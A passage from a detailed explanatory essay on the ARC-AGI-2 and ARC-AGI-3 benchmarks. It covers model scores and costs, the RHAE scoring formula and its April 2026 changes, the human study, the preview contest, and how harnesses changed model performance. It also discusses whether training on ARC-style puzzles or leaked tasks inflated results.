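Longer reasoning therefore explains only a modest part of the overall rise. Companies also trained models that scored far higher for the same money or less. Even at low effort, DeepSeek's model scored about fifteen times as high as o3 had in 2025, and at maximum effort it cost $0.04 per task. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 (X-High) scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, whereas o3 had scored 3.0% at $2.52 per task that spring.

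Better training had raised scores at every level of spending, so ARC Prize's launch claim about log-linear scaling was a poor predictor of how the next models would score. By December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that accuracy on these puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas.

Efficiency then improved quickly too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that GPT-5.2 (X-High) cost less than the $5 people earned per solved task. The model cost $1.90 per attempt, or about $3.60 per solved task. The essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the cost of that model's 90%-plus scores as negligible. Companies have published too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether these savings came from new ideas or from steady engineering.

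### A program without a neural network

Case and Danger, by contrast, used no neural networks in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It rates candidates by their errors and complexity, keeps the better ones and varies them, somewhat as evolution does. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge steer the search toward changes that look promising. A person can read every step of the resulting program.

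AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set (16 of 120 tasks). It used 30 seconds of CPU time per task, which cost $0.000035, or less than half a cent for the whole set. Its score is close to third place in the 2025 competition but well below first, though Case and Danger describe it as on par with the top three. The competition also used private tasks, which developers could not study in advance.

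AlexNot's better-guided search solved about one task in eight, which is still surprising because the foundation had designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute-force search. As with the program libraries of 2020, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the pattern-matchers.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC and reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private tasks a year earlier. The two scores may come from different tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses.

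### Evidence of training on ARC puzzles

If the leading models had been trained on huge numbers of ARC-style puzzles, a high score would be weaker evidence that they can solve unfamiliar ones.

The foundation's most concrete evidence comes from its test of Gemini 3. Models receive each puzzle as lists of integers, with a prompt that doesn't mention ARC or colours. But Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that the target was "Green (3)" and the pattern "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC's standard display uses for those numbers. A model that knew the ten colours but assigned them at random would match both numbers only about once in 90 tries. Gemini 3 had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC material and recognised the puzzle format from the numbers alone.

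A model trained on the web could have learned the colour code without seeing the hidden tasks, because the code appears in public puzzles, papers and software. The rules have also always allowed developers to use the public training tasks. Knowing that 3 is green gives little help in finding a task's rule. The passage proves exposure to ARC, but Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect on scores, or tell whether it was accidental or intentional.

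*ARC-AGI-3* describes a stronger form of exposure, in which a company could ask a model to invent and solve new ARC-style puzzles. A program could check the answers, and the company could train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The improved model could then repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the hidden set would be very different from ones the model had practised, so it would have little need to adapt to anything new. A private test set does not prevent this, because the model never has to see the hidden tasks.

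The foundation believes that something like this has happened, but its argument shows only that it could have. Ordinary web data would explain the colour code just as well as a deliberate training programme would. NVARC is better evidence that the method works, because its developers openly trained on synthetic puzzles and won, although their small model still missed three-quarters of the tasks.

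The semi-private tasks may also have leaked, a risk the foundation acknowledges. Every score above 30% in the table comes from that set.

Even if companies did train on millions of ARC-style puzzles, their models would have learned to solve a broad class of puzzles, including new ones, rather than just memorizing answers. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they trained on. However, a score on familiar-looking grids cannot show how much a model depends on practice.

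### The spread among late-2026 models

If general progress in AI were enough to explain the rise, models released at about the same time should have broadly similar scores. They do not. ARC Prize listed thirteen models between 7 October and 20 November 2026, of which these are ten:

| Model | Company | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% |
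| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 22.7% | 1.9% |

In the case of two NVIDIA models, training for the test evidently raised the score more than a year of progress in the field did. A 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA researchers, trained for this kind of puzzle, scored 24.03% in 2025. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which the company released about a year later, scored 1.9%. The public ARC puzzles had been on the web for years when Nemotron was released, so their availability alone does not produce a high score.

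Exposure alone doesn't convincingly explain the rise either. Anthropic released its small, medium and large models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, within about two weeks of one another, and they scored 61.3%, 83.9% and 93.3%. If they were trained on similar data, as models from one company often are, most of that 32-point spread comes from differences in capability. But Anthropic may have trained them differently, which would weaken the comparison.

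Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.4% on 21 July, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.6% just over three weeks later, on 13 August. A change in training aimed at ARC-style puzzles could explain the increase, but so could a general gain in reliability, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer incorrect.

Between June and November 2026, every model that scored above 85% came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies have a great deal of computing power and the money to generate millions of puzzles, so their lead could come from general gains in reasoning or from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-1 scores do not help distinguish these explanations, because the two tests share a format and the models come out in almost the same order on both. Most likely both contributed, but the published scores do not show how much each did.

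### The 2026 competition

The competition could provide cleaner evidence, because no company's servers have received its private tasks. Winners must also publish their code and methods, so outsiders can see how they trained their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets the target at 85% of the private tasks and offers $700,000 in total, including $150,000 for the first eligible entry to reach it. An earlier version of the rules described 2026 as the last year for ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle, but ARC Prize now intends to carry the $150,000 over to 2027 if nobody wins it.

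Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December 2026. Competitors have much better models to start from than they did a year ago. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page gives the competition's computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 each. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which anyone can download, scored 61.4% at a tenth of that price. However, that was the price on DeepSeek's servers, and the model may not fit on the competition's machines.

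## How ARC-AGI-3 works and how it is scored

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with 135 small games, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to act to get evidence about them, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows all the evidence at once and so mainly tests whether the solver can infer a rule from examples.

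*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, names four abilities that the games require. Exploration means trying actions to see what they do. Modelling, which the earlier tests also required, means learning how the game works well enough to predict the result of the next action. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for without being told what counts as winning. Planning and execution means finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and revising it when an action has an unexpected result.

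The foundation measures all four abilities with a single number, the count of actions a player needs in a game it has not seen before. Aimless exploration, a wrong model, a mistaken goal and a poor plan all waste actions. Only commands that affect the game count, so a model can reason at length or run code between moves without adding to its total. With only a single number, it is impossible to tell from a poor score which ability was missing.

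### What a player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees it as a picture, while a model receives 4,096 numbers from 0 to 15. *Actions*, a page in ARC Prize's developer documentation, lists the controls. Four keys usually stand for up, down, left and right. The effect of a fifth depends on the game, and could be to rotate or select an object. There is also an undo key, and the player can click on any cell. Each game uses some of these controls and shows the player which ones, but it doesn't show which cells respond to a click. The player can also restart the level, and must do so after losing.

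The games are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. An action may set off a short animation, such as an object sliding across the screen, which a model receives as a series of grids. When the player meets the winning condition, the next level begins.

The foundation's prompt for models starts with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to reply and what carries over to the next turn. People in the foundation's study got the same prompt, and neither they nor the models were told that this was an ARC test.

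The documentation also includes the code of a complete sample game, which is not one of the 135 but shows how a game unfolds. The first level has a single coloured block on a plain background. Pressing the keys or clicking on the background does nothing. Clicking on the block makes it disappear, and the next level opens with four blocks. The player can now guess that the goal is to clear the screen, and clicking on all four blocks confirms it. Later levels have 9, 16 and 64 blocks.

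A player who pressed two keys and clicked once on the background before trying the block would use four actions on a level that needs one. The three extra actions would go toward finding out how the game works. On the second level, the same player would need only the minimum, which is four actions.

The real games combine more rules. Suppose that in a later level of the sample game, red blocks vanished only after all the blue ones had gone, and clicking a red block too early brought a blue one back. A player used to clicking blocks in any order would see a red block stay put and a blue one reappear. They would have to guess the connection, test it in as few clicks as possible, and then plan the order of their clicks.

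### Rules for the designers

The foundation set up its own studio to make the games, with each developer working on three or four at a time. As on the earlier tests, the designers could draw only on core knowledge, which here includes basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. They also had to avoid numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". The foundation keeps the developers' name for each game secret because it might give away the goal, and publicly identifies the game by a four-character code, such as ls20.

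Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels get harder by combining what the player has already learned. The studio considers a game badly designed if it has one mechanic that merely grows in size, so it would reject the sample game, which has only five levels and uses the same rule in all of them. A person should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and most games take only a few minutes.

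Each game should also differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check for overlap between games, the foundation compares programs that solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

Taken literally, this test catches little more than duplicates. Suppose the shortest program for each of two games has 200 lines. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it needs at least 200 lines. It would reach the 50% mark only if the second game needed no extra code. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so in practice the test may catch somewhat more.

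### Checks against random play

A player who wins by luck has shown none of the four abilities, so the studio used software to look for games that random moves could beat. One check makes up to 50,000 random moves to find levels that anyone could finish by accident. A longer check makes a million random moves, which must fail to beat any level after the tutorial. The studio had found the commercial game engine Unity too slow and written its own, with a target of at least 1,000 frames per second. At that speed, a million moves take about 17 minutes.

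The sample game would fail badly, because even if every block were only one cell, a program clicking at random would clear all five levels in about 25,000 clicks on average.

Another check uses software to map the game. The software starts from the opening position, tries every available action, and records each new position, merging identical ones. The foundation can use the resulting network of positions, linked by actions, to calculate the probability that random moves would win. If the network is too large to explore fully, the foundation can still put bounds on that probability.

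Random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It beats the first level of ls20, one of the public games, once in 355 tries, about 28 times the limit. The foundation accepts some lucky wins on first levels because those levels are tutorials, and it gives them the least weight in the score.

### Public and hidden games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. Most of its games are therefore hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has 1,120 public tasks and 240 hidden ones. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of games and thousands of levels. The public games average seven levels, and at that rate the 135 games the studio kept would have about a thousand levels in all. The description therefore fits the 414 candidates the studio tested better than the 135 it kept.

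The foundation had matched the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets, but it deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's public and hidden games different. The public games are easier and designed more for clarity and fun. The hidden games combine more rules and mostly use mechanics that do not appear in the public set. A developer who trains a model on thousands of imitations of the public games should therefore gain less than with the earlier puzzles.

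Scores on the public games are also a poor guide to performance on the hidden ones, and the foundation says it will never put public scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little public scores can mean, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

### The human study

The foundation tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions three days a week. It paid each person $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants got one attempt at each game. They were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30.

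486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published six days before the date on the revised paper, gives 458 people. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had each finished every level on their own. If a game did not meet this requirement, the developers watched recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised or dropped it.

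The foundation describes testing each game on ten people. But 2,893 attempts at 414 games is an average of only seven, perhaps because the developers dropped weak candidates early. The foundation also did not count attempts of 30 actions or fewer. For the 25 public games, the number of players ranged from 10 to 54. Some of the results are:

| Game | Levels | People who played | People who finished |
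|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 183 | 342 | 145 |

The claim in the launch announcement that "Humans score 100%" means, as with ARC-AGI-2, that at least one person on the panel solved each item. Individual attempts at the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, succeeded only 42% of the time. The foundation has released recordings only for the public set, so outsiders cannot check how people did on the hidden games.

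Some of the study's conditions raise the 42% figure and others lower it. It is higher because it leaves out very short attempts and because the foundation discarded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. But half of all failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people evidently gave up long before the time limit. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the pay gave them a reason to move on. Some of those who failed also came close. In lf52, four people finished all ten levels and another four finished nine.

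The study also supplied the action counts against which the foundation scores models. Participants earned money for finishing a game, regardless of how many actions they took. Some still restarted a level after finding the solution, to finish it in fewer actions. If the count includes only the actions after the restart, it understates how many a first attempt took.

### From action counts to a score

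The ARC-AGI-3 score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions a model needed on each level with a human baseline, which is the number a typical successful first-time player needed. In its launch version, the calculation had three steps:

```
level score = min(1, h / a)²
game score  = (1·S1 + 2·S2 + ... + n·Sn) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
total score = average of all game scores
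```

Here h is the human baseline for the level, a is the number of actions the model took, and S1 to Sn are the scores for levels 1 to n. An unfinished level scores zero. The paper sets n at 5, although its design rules require at least six levels and the public games have six to ten. The formula works for any number of levels.

Take an invented game with five levels, in which a model finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline:

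| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Points toward the game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 8 | 16 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 45 | 90 | 25% | 8.3 |

The model scores 25% for the game. If it had finished only the first three levels in the same way, it would have scored 10%.

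The squaring penalises wasted actions more heavily. Without it, a model that needed twice the baseline number of actions would get half marks, which the foundation thought was too generous to separate nearly human play from clumsy play. Later levels carry more weight because they require understanding the whole game, whereas luck may be enough for the first. ARC Prize added both rules to its scoring software on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch. With neither rule, the model that finished three levels would have scored 30% instead of 10%.

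The foundation scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In the public game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. If the foundation added up the actions for a whole game, a few wasted actions on the sixth level would obscure how efficiently a model played the first. The general scoring approach comes from robot navigation, where a common measure credits a robot for both reaching its target and taking a short route.

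The same score can describe very different performances. A model would score 20% on the five-level game by matching the baseline on the first two levels and then getting stuck, or by finishing all five levels in about 2.2 times the baseline number of actions. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that the scores are also not comparable with those on the earlier tests. A model that scores 25% on ARC-AGI-2 failed three-quarters of the tasks, while a model with the same score on ARC-AGI-3 may have finished every level of every game.

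Running a leading model on a full set of games could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026, so the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. If people need 10 actions, the model gets 50. A level finished at the limit scores 4%, and a level not finished by then scores nothing. The paper illustrates the squaring with a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 and so scores 1%, but on the official leaderboard the foundation would stop that model after 50 actions.

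These rules push weak results very close to zero. In a six-level game, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, using three times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.5% overall. Models that scored below 1% at launch could therefore have finished quite a few early levels.

A score of 100% does not require perfect play, because the baseline allows more actions than either of two other counts for each level. The first is the foundation's estimate of the fewest actions that someone who already understood the game would need. The second is the fewest that any first-time player used. The difference between the two is roughly how many actions even the best newcomer needs to learn the game.

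### The changes of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch, the foundation changed the baseline and the cap on level scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records both changes, along with new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. Public scores from before and after that date are therefore not strictly comparable.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people tested. This excluded the best result, which might have been a fluke, but still set a high standard. By April, users had submitted nearly a million sets of results for the public games, and the foundation had noticed that luck could affect the baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing its consequences, and the wrong choice made the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well they played afterwards.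 If the second-best player had guessed correctly, others could match the baseline only if they did too.

The new baseline is the median among people who finished the level. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so if four people finish, the third-fastest sets the baseline.

Suppose ten people finish a level in 18, 21, 24, 26, 29, 31, 35, 40, 52 and 70 actions. The old baseline would be 21 and the new one 31. A model that took 42 actions would score 25% under the old rule and 54% under the new one.

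The new rule makes no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, because the second-fastest person also sets the median. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level, which has the largest weight. The baseline therefore became more lenient on levels that many people could do but did not change on some of the hardest.

The foundation raised the cap because, under the old one, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. Since April, a level can score up to 115%, so very efficient play on one level can make up for weaker play on another. The foundation also added a limit for each game, so that extra points cannot make up for unfinished levels. A model that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. According to the foundation,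 the changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models.

The order of the calculation matters under the new cap. The formula in the paper caps the ratio of actions and then squares it. With a cap of 1 the order made no difference, since 1 squared is 1, but with a cap of 1.15 a level could score as much as 1.15², or about 132%. According to the documentation, the ratio is squared first and the level score is then capped at 1.15. The release notes for the scoring software also describe the change as raising the "per-level score cap" from 100% to 115%. Because those notes cover the software that calculates the scores, 115% is very probably the real maximum. A model reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

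Under the new rules, a model can score 100% while doing worse than the median human on some levels, although the foundation wrote when announcing the changes that a model with 100% has matched or beaten the median human on every level of every game. If a model gets 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game, it needs only 70% on the fifth to score 100% on the game, so it can use about 20% more actions on that level than the baseline. If the software applied the cap before squaring instead of after, the model could use about 68% more actions than the baseline.

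## Why frontier models scored below 1% in spring 2026

The first models that ARC Prize tested on ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, all scored below 1%. Models released that September did far better. ARC Prize's trial of the format in the summer of 2025, in which simple search programs beat language models, partly explains the early scores.

### The preview contest

In July 2025 ARC Prize published three games, kept three others hidden, and gave developers 30 days to write programs that could play games they had not seen. It received twelve entries and ran eight of them on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

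| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Actions used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search with a map of positions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search with a map of positions | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
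| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The contest ranked entries by levels finished, so Blind Squirrel took second place although Fluxonian had a higher score. The score compared each program's action count with people's, and the language models look much better on that measure. Tomas Engine crashed often and finished only one level, yet it scored slightly more than a program that finished twelve. ARC Prize did not yet square the ratio of human to program actions, so these scores can't be compared with those of 2026.

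StochasticGoose came from Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes a small neural network that took the screen as input and predicted whether pressing each key or clicking each cell would change anything. The program tried actions, stored up to 200,000 results, trained the network on them, and then favoured actions that the network predicted would have an effect. It had no representation of a goal, and it erased the network and the stored results at each new level.

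In the game vc33, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned what was clickable. People finish the first level of that game in fewer than five actions. The 2026 leaderboard rules allow five times as many actions as people take, so ARC Prize would have stopped the program before its 25th click.

Blind Squirrel built a map of the positions it had seen and dropped actions that changed nothing or led back to an earlier position. When it finished a level, it worked backwards through the map, labelled each position with its distance from the finish, and trained a small network to rank moves by how much closer they led to the finish.

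The third-placed program used no learning at all. Its developers describe it in detail, in a paper by Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. It first divides the screen into areas of a single colour, which leaves far fewer places to click than the 4,096 cells. It sorts these areas into five groups by how much they look like buttons or objects. It also ignores the bar that shows how many moves remain, since otherwise every position would look new. Then it repeats this procedure:

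```
if the current position has an untried action in the allowed groups:
    try one at random and record where it leads
else if another known position has one:
    take the next step on the shortest known route there
else:
    allow the next group of actions
```

The method worked because the preview games were deterministic. The same action in the same position always had the same result, so the program never had to try anything twice. It failed on later levels that had too many positions to explore, such as ls20 from the third level on.

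Search was much faster. The time limits allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, but Fluxonian called GPT-4.1 before each action and managed only about 4,000. When Rudakov and colleagues limited their program to 4,000 actions per game, it still finished ten levels of the hidden games, while Fluxonian finished five. A program that moved at random finished six. The one-level gap between Fluxonian and random play means little because it compares a single run with the median of five runs. GPT-4.1 is a base model, so its result is a poor guide to how reasoning models of the time would have done.

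Search had another advantage because brute force could solve some of the games without any reasoning, as ARC Prize acknowledged. ARC Prize designed the 2026 games to resist random play and penalised wasted actions more heavily. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the Tufa Labs team, describes StochasticGoose as a brute-force method whose performance collapsed once the organisers scored action efficiency. By June 2026 Tufa Labs had switched to The Duck, a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The Duck took first place in the opening milestone round of ARC Prize's 2026 competition.

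### The scores from March to June 2026

The new rules removed the advantage of fast search, but the leading language models still made almost no progress. The Decoder, in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, reported the scores as ARC Prize first published them. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* gives different ones:

| Model | Company | March 2026 | April 2026 revision |
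|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The best score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and Opus replaced Gemini as the leader. Between the two sets of scores, ARC Prize had made the human baseline more lenient. This is consistent with most of the score changes, but it cannot explain why GPT-5.4's score fell, since the new baseline was never stricter than the old one.

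The next two models did no better: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Finishing only the first level of a six-level game at human pace earns 4.8% for that game. Across the 55 semi-private games, two such levels give a total of about 0.17% and five give about 0.43%. ARC Prize runs each model only once, so a few lucky first levels could have reversed the order.

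Around the start of June, Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, which is what a model would score by completing about 17 first levels at human pace. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the model succeeded on early levels and described the games in terms of objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had described pictures. The run cost more than $10,000.

Some of the rise may have come from the prompt. In the same thread, ARC Prize announced a new default prompt that told models they could carry information forward from turn to turn. It did not re-test the six earlier models, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that 1.5% was still the best score on the verified leaderboard on 30 June.

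### What went wrong in the games

ARC-AGI-3 records every action along with the model's written reasoning. ARC Prize studied 160 of these recordings from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it. They looked for patterns within each model's games and then across the two models, and a person checked the findings.

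Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown at the top left. Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two, and it scored 0%. In cn04, it discovered that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

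Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, and their reasoning often mentions Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others. A loose resemblance can justify a first guess, but the models went on to use actions testing the other game's rules. In ls20, the player moves around a map and must change a symbol until it matches another. GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and scored 0%.

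Winning a level did not always help either. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

A model could start a game correctly and still score below 1%. In ar25, Opus identified by its fourth action that objects moved as mirror images of each other, and it finished the first level. On the second level, it discovered the new element, a mirror axis that the player can move, but only at action 227. It then switched to invented rules about punching holes and scored 0.15%.

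In ARC Prize's view, the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on an explanation, often a wrong one, and acted on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 considered more explanations, including correct ones, but did not settle on one. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it recognised that there were two target outlines and a second character to switch to, but did not consistently act on this.

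The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the individual examples. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked for fuller descriptions of what it saw and what it planned to try. That prompt could have led it to produce more ideas. ARC Prize also gives no counts for the three kinds of failure, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that determined its choices. The recordings show that both models often perceived objects and their movements correctly, so misreading the screen cannot explain all the failures.

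### One short prompt and no tools

At launch, every model received the same 40-word prompt, with no advice on how to play and no tools for tasks such as running code. ARC Prize could not see whether a company's own servers used tools internally.

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted the official leaderboard to show how well models handle problems that nobody has prepared them for. It distinguished between building a system around the public games and building one for ARC-AGI-3 games in general by training it on imitations or giving it advice and tools suited to such games. In both cases, part of the score would measure the developer's intelligence. People in the human study had no briefing, practice or external tools, so the foundation thought the models should have none either.

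Critics suggested that the bare prompt and the missing software caused the low scores. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that a general intelligence should be able to face any new task on its own, and that if ordinary people need no special instructions for these games, such a system should not need them either.

ARC Prize saw some value in harnesses. It set up a separate community leaderboard for them, where developers report their own scores, and predicted that the most general ideas would eventually be built into commercial models. This had already happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a prompting technique from outside researchers and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

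### The same model with more help

Before the launch, ARC Prize had also worked with outside teams on harnesses. One problem they worked on was the length of the game record. Each screen contains 4,096 numbers, so a game of 250 actions produces more than a million, and a model that keeps every screen soon fills its context window.

A team at Duke University let the model write and run Python code to search its history. For example, it could retrieve an old screen and compare it with the current one without rereading everything in between. With this harness, a reasoning model solved all three public preview games in about as many actions as people needed.

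ARC Prize then tested such harnesses on the full public set, which their designers had not seen. The effect varied widely between games. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On bp35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

The tr87 result rules out two simple explanations for the launch scores: that Opus 4.6 couldn't read the numbers representing the screen, and that it lacked the ability to play any of the games well. With the harness, the same model played tr87 nearly as efficiently as people, using the same screen format.

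ARC Prize also concluded that success on games a harness was built for does not carry over to unseen ones. These two results give that conclusion little support, because tr87 and bp35 were both new to the designers, who had worked with ls20, ft09 and vc33. The harness worked on one and failed on the other. The Decoder reported that the 97.1% came from a known game and the 0% from an unfamiliar one, which does not match the paper's description of the test.

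The company Symbolica built a harness called Arcgentica, which divides the work among several copies of a model. One copy, the orchestrator, never interacts with the game directly. It assigns tasks to the other copies, such as finding out what a key does, and they report back in short written summaries. This lets the orchestrator keep track of the overall plan without storing thousands of screens.

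On launch day, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claimed a score of 36.08% on the 25 public games using Opus 4.6. The system finished 113 of 182 playable levels and won seven games, for $1,005. Symbolica compared this with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, at $8,900.

That comparison is unfair in one respect, because the 0.25% came from the hidden games. It is unclear how much this matters. The foundation's paper says that the public games are materially easier, but a later version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that the public games are harder and that scores on the semi-private games should be higher. Also, nobody had verified Symbolica's result.

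Still, the choice of games cannot account for most of the difference. Four of the public games in which the newer Opus 4.7 failed during the replay study also appear in Symbolica's results:

| Game | Opus 4.7 in the official setup | Opus 4.6 with Symbolica's harness |
|---|---|---|
| cd82 | 0% | 70.15% |
| cn04 | 0% | 97.60% |
| ka59 | 2.04% | 65.33% |
| ar25 | 0.15% | 83.28% |

An older model did well in the same games where its successor had failed to form or keep a correct theory. The successor's failures therefore depended heavily on what it could store, look up and test while playing, and were not fixed limits of the model.

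It is harder to tell whether Symbolica's harness helped by changing how the model stored information or by giving it written instructions. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv, the user who started it, noted that Symbolica considered the harness general. Chollet disagreed and called it "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific", pointing to its prompts. If he was right, some of the 36% is due to the people who wrote the prompts. A fairer test would have given the model the same memory and ability to delegate, but no advice about the games.

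Symbolica's system gave the model more help but still scored only 0.22% on bp35, the game on which Duke's harness had failed, and 4.76% on r11l, which all ten people who tried it had finished. A system would score 4.76% by completing the first of r11l's six levels at human pace and earning almost nothing on the rest.

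## Missing fluid intelligence or a test built around model weaknesses

Early scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 might have been low because models lacked an ability that people have, or because the ARC Prize Foundation built its tests around whatever models did badly. By mid-2026 both sides had argued their cases in some detail, and the published data are good enough to check several of their claims.

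### The argument from low scores

The foundation's case, which *ARC-AGI-3* gives most fully, runs roughly as follows:

1. A test of fluid intelligence needs tasks that are new to whoever takes it and that require only core knowledge.
2. Ordinary people solve such tasks without training or instructions, so the tasks demand no special expertise.
3. The leading models fail almost all of them, although they know far more facts than any person.
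4. The same models do very well in fields such as programming, where their training covers the subject and a computer can check the answers.
5. The best explanation is that models reason well only about subjects their training has covered, whereas people can also reason about new ones.
6. A system with that limit is not an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

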